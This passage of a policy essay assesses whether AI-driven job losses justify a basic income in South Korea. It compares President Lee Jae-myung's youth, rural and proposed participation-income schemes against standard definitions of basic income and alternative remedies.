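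The best reply is that a government may need to keep its options open before it knows which policy it wants. A leader who admits the present model might fail gives officials a reason to run trials, draft laws and save money. Refusing to name a policy can also be honest when no tested model exists, as Kim says is the case in his own subject.

But this only works if the options stay open. President Lee had already said on 13 July that he would put the extra tax revenue from the chip boom into strategic investment (Choi, 2026, *President Lee: Extra Chip Tax Revenue to Go to Four Areas*). The government can't also spend that money on cash payments to households, so its budgets could settle much of the question before the debate about distribution ends. Lee's promise to "experiment" is more useful than the general phrase, because running a trial means deciding who gets what, for how long, and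 how to tell whether it worked.

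## The argument that AI makes a basic income necessary

President Lee set out most of his reasoning three months before he met Hassabis. On 29 January 2026, after Hyundai Motor's union had opposed the use of humanoid robots, he told his senior aides that a world where robots work around the clock in dark factories was unavoidable. The Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots* (2026) reports his prediction that the owners of the means of production would amass enormous wealth while most people struggled to find jobs. He called for serious discussion of a basic society. According to The Korea Times' *Lee urges stronger social safety net* (2026), he sees "a growing consensus" that an AI-driven society needs such policies.

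His health ministry added the part about welfare in April. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches Institutionalization of Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Income'*, the government expects AI to separate income from labour, and thinks that a social security system designed for full employment is already collapsing. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will do much of the work that now earns people a living.
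2. New jobs at similar pay will not replace the lost ones.
3. Social insurance that depends on employment will then fail.
4. A regular payment to everyone is the best remedy.

Lee does not seem to have laid out the argument this way, and he only implied the last step in his question to Hassabis. Someone could accept all the earlier steps and still prefer a different remedy.

### How much work AI can do

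AI can already do a good deal of office work, and it is improving fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model fails at it half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The length doubles about every 3.6 months.

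An employer may get less from this than you would expect from the number, because someone has to find the failures. Suppose a firm gives a model ten three-day jobs and five come back wrong. If the work is software, automatic tests may find the failures in minutes, but if it is advice on a merger, someone has to read all ten answers closely, which could take days.

Models are also weaker where the work depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

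In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections of METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own work and 41 times those in Google's. This suggests that everyday work is much messier than test tasks. It does not refute METR's direct measurements, because Naam is criticising extrapolations.

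The gap may not last long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They rely partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, is making progress about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic has measured how far AI already does people's work in about 800 American occupations, from records of how customers use Claude. Oh Hyun-woo (2026) reports the results in the Korea Development Institute's magazine *Nara Economy*. Computer programmers score highest at 74.5%, followed by customer service staff at 70.1%. About 30% of occupations score zero, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders. The most exposed quarter of occupations pay about 47% more on average than those that score zero.

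Chang Ji-yeon gives a lower estimate for South Korea in a policy paper on the Lee government's promotion of AI: 9.8% of workers have jobs that generative AI could automate, and 15.9% have jobs in which it could assist them. Such estimates go out of date quickly because they depend on what models could do when researchers made them. Chang also reports that 51.8% of Korean workers use generative AI for their jobs, about twice the American share.

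Lee's argument is therefore well supported for much office work. But his own example was factory robots, and tests of software skill don't show how soon robots can replace most manual workers.

### Young Koreans and AI

The clearest signs of job losses in South Korea are among young people. In August 2026 the Bank of Korea, the central bank, published a note that used pension records and the official labour force survey. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reports that the number of workers aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 in the four years to June 2026. Of those lost jobs, 268,000 (94%) were in industries highly exposed to AI. Over the same period people in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs, mostly in the same industries.

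Hong (2026), in *Youth Jobs Disappear First in the AI Era*, reports that information services lost 31.4% of their young workers, publishing 27.4%, and computer programming and systems management 16.6%. The bank's explanation is that AI does the tasks firms used to give to new recruits, such as tidying data and drafting documents, while experienced staff know enough to use it well.

These totals probably overstate what AI has done. South Korea has fewer people in their twenties each year because of its low birth rate, so the number of young workers would have fallen anyway. The number of exposed jobs also depends heavily on which industries are classed as exposed. Park (2026), in *Young Korean workers hit hardest as AI automation slashes jobs*, reports that exposed industries accounted for just over half of young people's job losses in July 2026, not 94%.

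Comparing young people with each other avoids the population problem. Graduates of four-year universities used to have about the same unemployment rate as less educated people their age. Since generative AI arrived, their rate has been 7.0%, against 5.4% for the others. Graduates do more of the analytical work that AI does well, so one would expect this gap if AI were partly responsible. Youth employment also fell more in industries that use AI to automate work than in those that use it to assist workers.

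Even so, Oh Samil, who leads the bank's employment research, thinks AI is speeding up changes that had already begun and is not clearly the main cause. Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Employers have long preferred experienced recruits, and remote work gives juniors fewer chances to learn from colleagues.

The timing of the job losses also supports his caution. In October 2025 the bank had counted about 200,000 youth jobs lost over three years in work exposed to AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years*. The newer figure is 268,000 over four years, and both work out to about 67,000 a year. If the two counts are comparable, the losses did not speed up while models went from one-hour tasks to much longer ones. Either employers are slow to reorganise around AI, or most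 of the losses had other causes.

Some of young Koreans' employment problems began long before ChatGPT. The Asia Business Daily's *Decline in Labor Force Participation Among Young Men* reports that the share of men aged 25 to 34 who work or look for work has fallen by 7.6 percentage points since 2000. The Bank of Korea partly blames the loss of less skilled jobs in manufacturing and construction. The number of young people who are "resting", meaning not working, looking for work, studying or caring for anyone, has also risen. The Korea Times' *More young Koreans opt out of labor market amid AI shift* (2026) gives their share as 14.6% in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, and 22.3% in 2025.

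A March 2026 report by the Korea Labor Institute, a state-funded research body, found that youth employment fell by 15% between 2022 and 2024 in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to Oh Hyun-woo's summary. At firms that had adopted more AI, youth employment stopped growing after 2023. These findings link the change more closely to AI than industry totals do, though the firms that adopted more AI may also be the ones that hired too many people during the pandemic.

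A partner at a Korean law firm told Oh Hyun-woo that AI does the work of three junior employees. Because South Korea makes it hard to dismiss staff, he said, firms stop hiring instead.

### Whether new jobs will replace the lost ones

Lee argued that workers cannot stop robots, just as they could not stop the steam engine. The comparison weakens his case for a basic income, because industrial economies later created far more jobs than the steam engine destroyed. He needs to explain why AI would have a different effect on jobs.

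The usual reason for expecting AI to differ from earlier automation is that it might also do the new jobs that automation creates. A power loom could replace a weaver, but it could not keep the mill's accounts or manage its sales, so the mill needed more clerks as it grew. An AGI could do both the weaver's job and the clerk's. The models of 2026 are not that general, so the argument applies mainly if Hassabis's forecast for 2030 comes true.

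Lee Kyoung-jun, a professor at Kyung Hee University, takes the opposite view in the same issue of *Nara Economy*. He argues that when AI makes a service cheaper, people want much more of it. His best example is the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, whose translators used to put about 20 articles a day into English and now handle more than 500 with AI. He says expert translators who check the results have become more valuable. But he gives no figures for the number of translators or their pay, and the newspaper could have increased its output 25-fold without hiring any more of them.

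In Anthropic's American data, the number of people aged 22 to 25 starting jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI was 14.3% lower in 2024 than two years earlier. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market* finds little evidence so far that AI has reduced the number of jobs in member countries, although it affects some groups more than others. These results are compatible, because total employment changes very slowly if firms stop hiring beginners but keep their existing staff.

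The "similar pay" part of the claim has better support in South Korea. In October 2026 the Bank of Korea published another note, on the quality of young people's jobs. Jun (2026), in *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality*, reports that more young people have taken temporary or daily work since 2023. In earlier slumps they mostly waited for a good job, which raised the unemployment rate, but now they more often accept a worse one. Hong adds that the number entering good, regular jobs has shrunk by about 15 to 20%, and that the pay gap between regular and non-regular workers has widened.

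AI is again only one of the causes. The bank also blames rules that make it expensive to replace existing workers, and growth that depends on chipmakers, which create few regular jobs. A government that accepted this explanation would start with employment law and industrial policy.

### The labour share

Workers can also lose ground without losing their jobs. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, mostly as wages. The rest goes mainly to the owners of companies, land and other assets. It can be written as:

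labour share = total pay ÷ total income = pay per worker ÷ income produced per worker

The labour share therefore falls whenever output per worker grows faster than pay. Suppose 100 accountants produce 10 billion won of income a year for their firm and receive 6 billion of it, a labour share of 60%. With AI, the same 100 people produce 12 billion and receive 6.3 billion. Everyone has kept their job and had a 5% pay rise, but the labour share has dropped to 52.5%.

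A boom in one industry can have the same effect. Suppose workers receive 20% of the income at chipmakers and 60% everywhere else. If chipmakers grow from a tenth of the economy to a fifth, the national labour share falls from 56% to 52%, even though no firm has changed how it divides its income.

South Korea's chip boom may be lowering the share in this way. Large bonuses have the opposite effect because they count as pay, but they can be very uneven. *Nara Economy* notes that Samsung Electronics' 2026 bonus deal left out about 35,000 subcontracted workers at its sites.

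Office use of AI may not have changed the split much yet. Bank of Korea researchers found that AI saves Korean workers 1.5 hours a week, or 3.9% of their working time, without a matching rise in output, according to Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*. If people do the same work in less time and rest for the remaining time, they are keeping the gain themselves, though that could change once employers notice.

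A falling labour share is a good reason to tax profits more or spread ownership more widely. It is a weaker reason for a basic income, because the accountants in the example are better off than before and still live on their wages. Owners could amass wealth as Lee warns even if his warning about jobs proves wrong.

### Who falls outside Korean social insurance

South Korea pays for pensions, health care, unemployment benefit and some other protections largely through contributions from people's earnings. AI could weaken this system by leaving more people without cover or by shrinking the earnings that fund it.

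Many people already lack employment insurance. Kim Ki-tae (2026) of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs explains in *Technological Transformation, Social Risks, and Policy Responses* that it has applied to people who work at least 15 hours a week or 60 hours a month. The labour ministry plans to replace this rule with an earnings test of 800,000 won a month from 2027, if parliament agrees. Someone who teaches 12 hours a week at 20,000 won an hour earns about a million won a month, so she would qualify only under the new test.

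Freelancers are a larger group. About 10 million people reported income from freelance services in 2023, compared with about 21 million who filed as employees. The first figure shows how many people earn at least some money outside an ordinary job. It is not a count of the uninsured, because many freelancers also work as employees and some have insurance.

A graduate who has never found a job does not qualify for unemployment benefit, which replaces the wages of people who have lost an insured job. The state pays allowances for children and a basic pension to many older people. The health ministry calls the adults in between a "blind spot", which slightly overstates the gap, because poorer jobseekers can apply for a means-tested allowance. But if AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, it creates joblessness that employment insurance does not cover.

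The funding problem is more speculative. At a forum in June 2026, Kim Ki-tae warned that contributions would dry up if wages disappeared, just as more people needed help. Kwon Yong-jin of Seoul National University Hospital gave the example of health insurance, where people who lose their jobs move from the employees' scheme to the one for everyone else and probably have lower incomes to pay from. But the funding would fail only if total earnings fell a long way, and Kim notes in his article that employment and unemployment rates in the major economies were stable until at least 2025. The ministry is right that the system has gaps, but it is not yet "collapsing".

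A government could also repair the system without replacing it. Kim discusses a plan to charge contributions on all income from work, whatever the contract. It would cover many freelancers, though officials find it hard to check freelancers' expenses, and people who would have to pay more may resist. The plan would not help if income from work vanished. The state would then have to tax profits or wealth, but it could spend the money on unemployment benefit and health care as easily as on a basic income.

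### Other remedies

Two cases help compare the alternatives. A 50-year-old translator loses a job that paid 4 million won a month and finds warehouse work that pays 2.4 million. A 24-year-old law graduate cannot find a firm that will hire her.

**Retraining** helps both of them if there are good jobs to train for. The government already gives people 3 to 5 million won towards courses over five years. Noh Se-ri of the Korea Labor Institute, who spoke at the June forum, expects AI to change the tasks within most jobs more than it removes whole jobs, and wants policy to focus on helping workers adapt. Current subsidies pay firms for each person they hire, but Oh Samil would pay them to train and mentor young people instead. As Kim Ki-tae points out, though, training has limited value if employers need fewer workers overall.

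**Wage insurance** pays people part of the difference, usually for a year or two, when they take a job that pays less than their last one. If it covered half the gap, the translator would get 800,000 won a month. It encourages people to go back to work quickly. The graduate would get nothing because she has no earlier wage.

**Shorter hours** can spread the remaining work among more people. Noh suggests learning from Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, under which firms cut hours in a downturn and social insurance replaces much of the lost pay. With a similar scheme, the translator might have kept her job and spent the free days learning to check AI translations. But the German scheme protects people who already have jobs, and it suits a temporary slump better than permanent automation.

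**Means-tested support** can reach both women if their households are poor enough. It gives more to people in need than a basic income with the same budget would, and Kim notes that a basic income could reduce inequality less than the present system for the same money. But a husband's salary may disqualify the translator, and people lose benefits as they earn more, so they gain less from extra work.

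A basic income would reach the graduate immediately, and she would not have to prove that AI was the reason nobody hired her. It would help the translator much less, because 300,000 won a month would replace less than a fifth of her lost pay. Kim estimates that paying everyone that amount would cost more than 180 trillion won a year.

Whether a basic income is better than means-tested aid depends largely on how many people need help. A means test saves a great deal of money if 5% of adults need help but much less if 60% do, and the state still has to check everybody's income. A basic income therefore becomes more attractive as AI replaces more human work, but it is hard to justify on the evidence about employment in 2026 alone.

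Lee's government has not accepted the last step of the argument either. According to The Asia Business Daily, the health ministry's pilot for 2027 gives priority to a participation income, which people receive only if they do something socially useful. The ministry chose this partly because of concerns that unconditional cash would discourage people from working.

### Basic income as insurance

Lee said that robots were certain to arrive and would probably cause mass joblessness. According to Kim Yong-beom, Hassabis said that the effect on jobs was hard to predict but agreed that basic income was needed. These two statements fit together best if Hassabis meant basic income as a precaution.

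Kim Ki-tae made the case for precaution at the June forum. He accepts that AI may have little effect on jobs. But Korean building rules account for an earthquake that comes about once in 2,400 years, because the damage would be terrible. Such an earthquake has only about a 2% chance of happening in any 50-year period, and mass unemployment from AI looks much more likely. Someone who gave each of the first three premises a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of all three at about 22%.

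The comparison is good, but it supports preparing for a basic income more than paying one now. Reinforcing a building adds a modest, one-time cost, whereas a full basic income costs a large sum every year, whether or not the jobs disappear. A closer equivalent to reinforcement would be passing the law in advance, making sure the state can pay every resident, and deciding which taxes would rise.

The strongest reply is that governments often act too late. Kim points out that safety nets have historically appeared only after people had suffered without them. A small existing payment would be much easier to increase in a crisis than a new one would be to create. It would also help people who have been harmed by AI but cannot prove it.

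Ordinary insurance works because only a few members suffer a loss at any one time, so the others can pay for them. Mass automation would hit a large share of workers at once, and they could not insure each other. The money would have to come from whoever gained, most likely the owners of AI and chip companies. A basic income that relied on taxes on wages would run short when many workers lost their wages, which is when they would need it.

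A government could pass a law now that starts the payments only when conditions get bad enough. This would save most of the cost if the jobs remain, but someone has to choose how to measure those conditions. The unemployment rate alone would have missed much of what the Bank of Korea described in October, because many young people had taken temporary work and no longer counted as unemployed. A better trigger would also include pay, hours and the number of young people starting regular jobs.

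## Basic income and which of Lee's schemes count as one

South Korea could build a basic income on earlier schemes. Since 2016 Lee has introduced or proposed at least six linked to the idea, from quarterly payments for 24-year-olds in one city to a promise of money for the whole population. None of the schemes that have paid anyone fully meets the standard definition of a basic income.

Lee knows that definition well. The Asia Business Daily notes that in 2016 he and Lee Han-joo, now his special adviser on policy, published a Korean translation of *What Is Basic Income*, by Daniel Raventós, the head of Spain's basic income network. Where Lee's schemes depart from the definition, the reasons are more likely to be financial and political than a misunderstanding of it.

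### The five features

Most researchers start from the definition of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. BIEN's *About basic income* breaks it down into five features:

1. Regular: people receive it at set intervals, such as every month, and not as a one-off grant.
2. Cash: people decide what to spend it on. Food, services and "vouchers dedicated to a specific use" do not qualify.
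3. Individual: each person gets a separate payment, instead of one per household.
4. Universal: everyone gets it.
5. Unconditional: there is no means test, and nobody has to work or show willingness to work.

Torry (2024), in *Basic Income A Brief History of the Idea*, points out that the definition does not say how large the payment should be, how often it should come or who "all" are. A payment of one won a year to every Korean would meet it. A government has to decide whether "all" means citizens, permanent residents or anyone who has lived in the country for a few years.

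Some organisations also require a basic income to meet a minimum amount. BIEN's *Relaxing Conditions on 'Basic Income'* gives the example of GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash in Kenya and requires a basic income to cover basic living expenses.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whose book *Real Freedom for All* is the best-known defence of basic income, cares most about the fifth feature. As Seok Jae-eun (2018) summarises his reasoning in *An Evaluation of Various Basic Income Proposals*, people are only free if they can turn down a bad job, and they can't do that if the state stops paying them when they refuse work. He therefore insists on no conditions, but is flexible about the amount and about whether children and older people receive it. His flexibility about the amount is in some tension with his reasoning, because nobody can turn down a job on 20,000 won a month.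 Seok, a professor of social welfare at Hallym University, is stricter about the amount for this reason.

### Negative income tax, minimum income and participation income

Three other policies are easy to confuse with a basic income. A **negative income tax** pays people part of the gap between their earnings and a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 million won a month and the state pays half the gap:

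payment = ½ × (1,000,000 − earnings)

Someone who earns 600,000 won would get another 200,000. People who earn more than the threshold would pay tax, in this example 50% of everything above it.

A **minimum-income guarantee** tops up incomes that fall below a floor. If the floor is 500,000 won, someone who earns 200,000 gets 300,000, and someone who earns 600,000 gets nothing. The table compares what a person living alone would end up with under both policies and under a basic income of 500,000 won a month, funded by a 50% tax on all earnings.

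| Monthly earnings (won) | Basic income | Negative income tax | Minimum-income guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 200,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| 600,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 2,000,000, before tax |

The basic income and the negative income tax leave everyone with the same amount, but under a basic income the state pays everyone first and taxes them later. A woman who loses her job in March therefore still gets her April payment without telling anyone, whereas under a negative income tax the state has to find out that her earnings have fallen before it can pay her. The minimum-income guarantee is cheaper, but in this simple form people gain nothing from their first 500,000 won of earnings.

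South Korea already has a minimum-income guarantee, called the livelihood benefit. *Health Ministry to Raise Livelihood Benefit Threshold to 35% by 2030* (Shin Do-kyung, 2026) reports that it will pay a person living alone up to about 875,000 won a month in 2027, far more than any of Lee's schemes has paid. But applicants have to be poor enough, and the rules also consider their cars and any relatives who could support them. The government is relaxing both rules, and from the second half of 2027 it will stop counting relatives' means for households with a severely disabled member.

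The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a **participation income**. In *The Case for a Participation Income* (Atkinson, 1996), he disagreed with the many supporters of a "citizen's income", another name for basic income, who wanted it to replace social insurance. To make the idea easier to accept, he also gave up the fifth feature and required recipients to contribute to society, though without a means test. A summary that BIEN has published counts paid work, unpaid care, volunteering and education as contributions, and people who are disabled or unable to work would also qualify. A nurse, her student son and her husband who looks after his mother would all get the money. The state would have to check almost everybody to find the very few people who didn't qualify.

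### Seongnam and Gyeonggi

As mayor of Seongnam, Lee introduced a "youth dividend" in 2016. Every 24-year-old who had lived in the city for at least three years received 250,000 won a quarter for a year, or 1 million won in total, whatever their income and whether or not they worked. Kim Myoungjung, a researcher at the NLI Research Institute in Japan, writes in *How to Reduce the Gap That Covid Widened?* (2021) that Lee chose this age because people tend to finish university at about 24 and he wanted to help those who had not found a job.

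The city paid in local gift certificates. Recipients could use them at traditional markets, small shops and restaurants, but not at large supermarkets, big restaurants or nightlife venues. Lee wanted the money to help small businesses as well as young people.

It is debatable whether the certificates count as cash. A 24-year-old could spend them on a winter coat or a month of lunches, so they were not restricted to a specific use. But she could not put them in a savings account, and a landlord would probably not have accepted them as rent. All of Lee's later schemes with a known form of payment have the same weakness.

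After becoming governor of Gyeonggi in 2018, Lee extended the payment to 24-year-olds across the province from 2019, under the name "youth basic income". He then said on a television programme that he wanted to offer it to all of Gyeonggi's residents, and eventually to everyone in the country.

In May 2020, during the pandemic, Gyeonggi gave each of its residents, including foreigners, 100,000 won in local currency, according to Kim Myoungjung. Lee called this a "disaster basic income", and it was separate from the national government's emergency payments. It had no age limit, but it was a one-off grant. The province announced another round for February 2021, but two payments nine months apart do not amount to a regular income.

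### The shrinking pledge

Lee's national plans have changed a great deal. When he first sought his party's presidential nomination, in 2017, he proposed giving 28 million people 1 million won a year each in vouchers. Everyone under 30 or over 65 would have qualified, but people in between would have qualified only if they were disabled or worked as farmers or fishers.

By July 2021 Lee was proposing to pay everyone, but a smaller amount. Oh reports in *The Core of Universal Welfare 'Basic Income' Heats Up* that he wanted to start with 500,000 won a year, in two instalments. His long-term goal was 500,000 won a month, which he put 10 to 20 years away or more. His rivals within the party were scathing. Former prime minister Chung Sye-kyun said the plan was "not cost-effective" and would do little about inequality, and Lee Nak-yeon, a former party leader, called it a fantasy unless there was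 a plan to fund it.

The starting amount had halved again by the presidential election of March 2022. According to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung Will Not Pursue Basic Income Pledge*, the party promised that a presidential committee would lead a public discussion, after which every citizen would receive 250,000 won a year in local currency. The party aimed to raise this to 1 million won a year before the end of the term. The starting amount was equivalent to about 21,000 won a month. In Seongnam, a 24-year-old had received 250,000 won per quarter.

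When a politician has a fixed budget, a scheme that covers more people usually gives each of them less. But the 2022 pledge was also the closest Lee has come to BIEN's definition, because it covered everyone, every year, without conditions.

Lee lost the election, and in January 2023 he became chair of his party's Basic Society Committee, which held that the state should help to guarantee housing and finance as well as income.

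### The retreat of 2025

Lee dropped the pledge before the early election of June 2025. He had signaled the change at a press conference that January, when he said that creating wealth now mattered more than distributing it. In April a campaign official told Asia Economy that even the payment of 250,000 won a year would be difficult to carry out, and that the team had never discussed it as a pledge. Lee's first official visit as a candidate was to a company that designs AI chips.

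The newspaper saw this as an attempt to win centrist and conservative voters, since conservatives had long attacked basic income as a handout. The party's booklet of pledges left out the words "basic income" and "basic society", according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae Myung Shifts Focus from "Basic" Series to AI* (2025). But it promised to "create a society that guarantees the basic lives of all citizens", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any welfare policy.

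Lee had given up the national payment, but he was still offering a rural one when he won the election. On 3 May, a month before the vote, he held up a placard near a beach in Gangwon province that called for the immediate introduction of a basic income for farming and fishing communities. A photograph of him with the placard accompanies Financial News' *Lee pushes ahead with basic income plan* (2026). On 22 May he announced on Facebook that he would set up a committee on the basic society.

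### The rural pilot

The rural scheme is the only one of the six that Lee's national government has started to pay. As of 31 October, residents of 17 counties receive 150,000 won a month in gift vouchers, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 69 counties the government has designated as losing population.

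That day Lee made an unannounced trip to Yeongyang and Cheongsong, two counties in North Gyeongsang province. He wrote afterwards that the programme was supporting people's livelihoods and bringing life to local shopping streets, and he promised to extend it to more areas. He based this assessment on conversations with residents and shopkeepers, who had reason to be pleased with the programme.

The payment is 1.8 million won a year, more than seven times the starting amount in the 2022 pledge. A couple with two children would receive 600,000 won a month if all four qualify.

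### The framework bill

Lee's party also wants to write the basic society into law. Shin Jung-hoon, who chaired the National Assembly's public administration committee, introduced a Basic Society Framework Act. It would require the government to draw up a comprehensive plan that guarantees "basic lifetime income" and provides basic services. In February 2026 Kim Woo-young, a lawmaker close to the president, wanted to pass the bill by the end of June, and argued that the party should improve it later instead of waiting for a perfect one.

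That deadline passed, and on 21 July another lawmaker from the party, Park Ju-min, was still urging the Assembly to speed up, as Bae Jung-won reports in *Park Ju-min: Lee Government Must Make Basic Society Policies* (2026). The Assembly does not appear to have passed the bill by early December.

Even if it does, South Korea might not get a basic income. At a forum on the bill, Eun Min-soo, from a presidential committee on local autonomy, proposed a "lifetime basic allowance" that would vary with people's needs at each stage of life. If the state added a payment for adults who get neither child allowances nor the basic pension, it could say it guaranteed an income for life, although some of those payments might still have means tests or other conditions.

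### The health ministry's plan for 2027

The health ministry has been working on that gap in the middle. By 10 April 2026 it had set up a task force on the basic society, led by the minister, that included a Basic Income Planning Team. The Asia Business Daily describes the team as the first devoted to basic income in any central government department. The ministry also commissioned a study of ways to introduce a basic income, and hoped to include a pilot in the 2027 budget.

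But the participation income that the health ministry's team planned to try first, for young and middle-aged adults, would be conditional and would need a system to certify and monitor recipients' activities. The newspaper reported this 17 days before Lee put his question to Hassabis.

In July the government was considering a narrower plan to pay young people who were "resting" or had withdrawn from society, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Basic Income Considered for Resting and Reclusive Young People* (2026). Recipients would probably have to take part in care, environmental or cultural work for the public good. The health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong, said on the radio on 17 July that she was aiming for a pilot in 2027 but that nothing was settled, as Gu Ye-ji reports in *Minister Jeong Eun-kyeong: Youth Income Pilot Targeted for Next Year* (2026).

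At the end of October the ministry was still doing research. In *Welfare Vice Minister*, Jo (2026) quotes Vice Minister Hyun Soo-yup as saying that the ministry would listen to what young people want and consider fair. As of early December, it does not seem to have announced an amount, start date or budget for the pilot. A launch in 2027 is still possible, but the ministry has little time left if it wants to start early in the year.

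### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Regular | Cash | Individual | Universal | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seongnam youth dividend, from 2016: 250,000 won a quarter | Yes, for one year | Local gift certificates | Yes | No, only age 24 | Yes |
| Gyeonggi youth basic income, from 2019: 250,000 won a quarter | Yes, for one year | Local currency | Yes | No, only age 24 | Yes |
| Gyeonggi disaster payment, May 2020: 100,000 won | No | Local currency | Yes | Yes, within the province | Yes |
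| 2022 pledge: 250,000 won a year at first | Yes | Local currency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rural pilot, running in October 2026: 150,000 won a month | Yes | Gift vouchers | Yes | No, only 17 counties | Yes |
| Participation income, planned for 2027: no amount announced | Not announced | Not announced | Probably | No, mainly young people outside work | No |

If local currency counts as cash, Lee's 2022 pledge is his only scheme that qualifies as a basic income, and he never carried it out. Otherwise, he has never proposed a basic income in detail.

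Seok's test gives a harsher result. She scores each scheme from 0 to 1 for universality, lack of conditions and sufficiency of the amount, and a scheme fails if any score is below 0.5. To pass on amount, it must pay at least half the livelihood benefit. The youth dividend was worth about 83,000 won a month when the benefit for a single person was about 496,000, so it scored 0 for amount and failed. Lee's 2017 plan offered the same amount and failed for the same reason.

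The rural pilot, which began after she wrote, would fail too. Its 150,000 won is about 17% of the livelihood benefit planned for 2027, and the youth dividend was about 17% of the benefit in 2017. By this measure Lee's payments have become no more generous in a decade, although the rural one goes to people of all ages and does not stop after a year.

### A step towards basic income, or something else

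Lee's supporters can reply that no country would introduce a full basic income overnight. *Conditions and Tasks for Introduction of Basic Income System* (Kang Shin-wook and colleagues, 2021) includes two chapters in favour of a gradual approach. The government could pay everyone a small amount and raise it over time, or start with one group and add others. In one chapter, the proposed first stage is 300,000 won a month for everyone. On this view, the youth dividend and the 2022 pledge were reasonable places to begin.

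The youth payment expanded from one city to a province with about a quarter of the country's people. It also gave officials experience in paying residents without asking about their income, which would save time in an emergency.

But the payment spread only to new places, not to new age groups, and people in Gyeonggi still lost it at 25, just as in Seongnam. Seok mentions Korean critics who see little difference between such schemes and the allowances that welfare states have long paid to groups such as children. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* calls unconditional payments to selected residents "guaranteed income" instead. First steps towards basic income often go no further. Kang and colleagues found that none of the countries in their review of foreign trials had made basic income the foundation of its safety net, and that the trials were very vulnerable to political change.

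One way to judge a scheme is to ask whether it would still serve its purpose if the government removed the restriction. If Lee had extended the youth dividend to 25-year-olds, and then to 26-year-olds, each extension would have cost more, but the scheme would still have helped young people who could not find work. It could therefore have grown into a basic income.

The rural pilot is different because Lee wants it to keep people in shrinking counties and attract new ones. A couple in Seoul considering a move to Yeongyang would gain 300,000 won a month in vouchers, assuming newcomers qualify. If Seoul paid the same amount, they would lose that reason to move. The government can extend the payment to all 69 counties without much difficulty, but extending it to the whole country would mean giving up one of the main aims. The pilot is therefore better described as a regional policy that takes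 the form of a basic income. The government can still learn a good deal about basic income from it, because residents receive the money whether they work or not.

A participation income is harder to judge because its condition is what makes it popular. Robert Goodin, a political theorist who would rather give people money and "let them get on with it", concedes that voters will never accept "something for nothing". If he is right, a payment with a mild condition may be the only kind that can survive an election. South Korea offers some support for this view, since Lee dropped his unconditional pledge when he needed centrist voters. Seok, who is strict about the amount, would also tolerate such a condition.

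There is also a case for the condition on its merits. In *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, Pérez-Muñoz argues that people who have to do something useful will probably meet more of society's unmet needs than people who can choose whether to volunteer. A village where many old people live alone might get more visitors if the state paid for visits. But then the payment starts to look like a wage, and the government could hire carers instead.

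The condition would be particularly awkward for the isolated or reclusive young people the ministry now has in mind. The ministry's figures show that their share of all young people rose from 2.4% in 2022 to 5.2% in 2024. Someone who has barely left his bedroom for a year may need money and company more than most, but he is also among the least able to turn up for a weekly river clean-up. Officials would have to either assess his state of mind in order to excuse him or refuse to pay him.

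The Korean plan is also much narrower than Atkinson's. He would have paid people with ordinary jobs too, so nobody would lose the money by finding work. The ministry seems to be thinking only of people outside the labour market. If recipients lose the payment when they start an ordinary job, the scheme is closer to a public jobs programme for the young unemployed, and it would give them a reason to hesitate before accepting work. If they keep it, and parents who stay at home with a baby get it too, the scheme would be close to what Atkinson proposed, and a later government could turn it into a basic income by dropping the eligibility checks.

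## What trials of regular cash payments have found

Opponents of basic income usually predict that recipients will work less, while supporters predict that they will be healthier and happier. Researchers can test both claims by choosing recipients at random from a pool of similar people and giving the others little or nothing. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the money is the likely cause. Stanford's Basic Income Lab lists 181 programmes of regular, unconditional payments in the United States, according to Corinth and Mayhew (2026), though not all chose recipients at random.

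South Korea has one large randomised trial, which the city of Seoul set up as a rival to basic income. The evidence on Lee's schemes is weaker.

Gyeonggi's youth basic income is hard to evaluate because every 24-year-old who had lived there long enough was eligible. Researchers could compare recipients with 24-year-olds in Seoul, but Seoul has a different job market. They could also use 25-year-olds in Gyeonggi, but that group has had an extra year to find work. In a 2019 survey by the province's own research institute, about 80% of recipients were satisfied with the payment, but this is weak evidence that it worked because most people would be satisfied with free money. The payment was also small and short-lived, so any effect on work was probably too weak to detect.

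### The rural pilot

The rural pilot has produced much more data. It began in ten counties in February 2026, and seven more started paying in August. By the end of October about 493,000 people had applied and the government had paid out 516.8 billion won in vouchers, according to Financial News' *150,000 Won a Month in 17 Counties* (2026).

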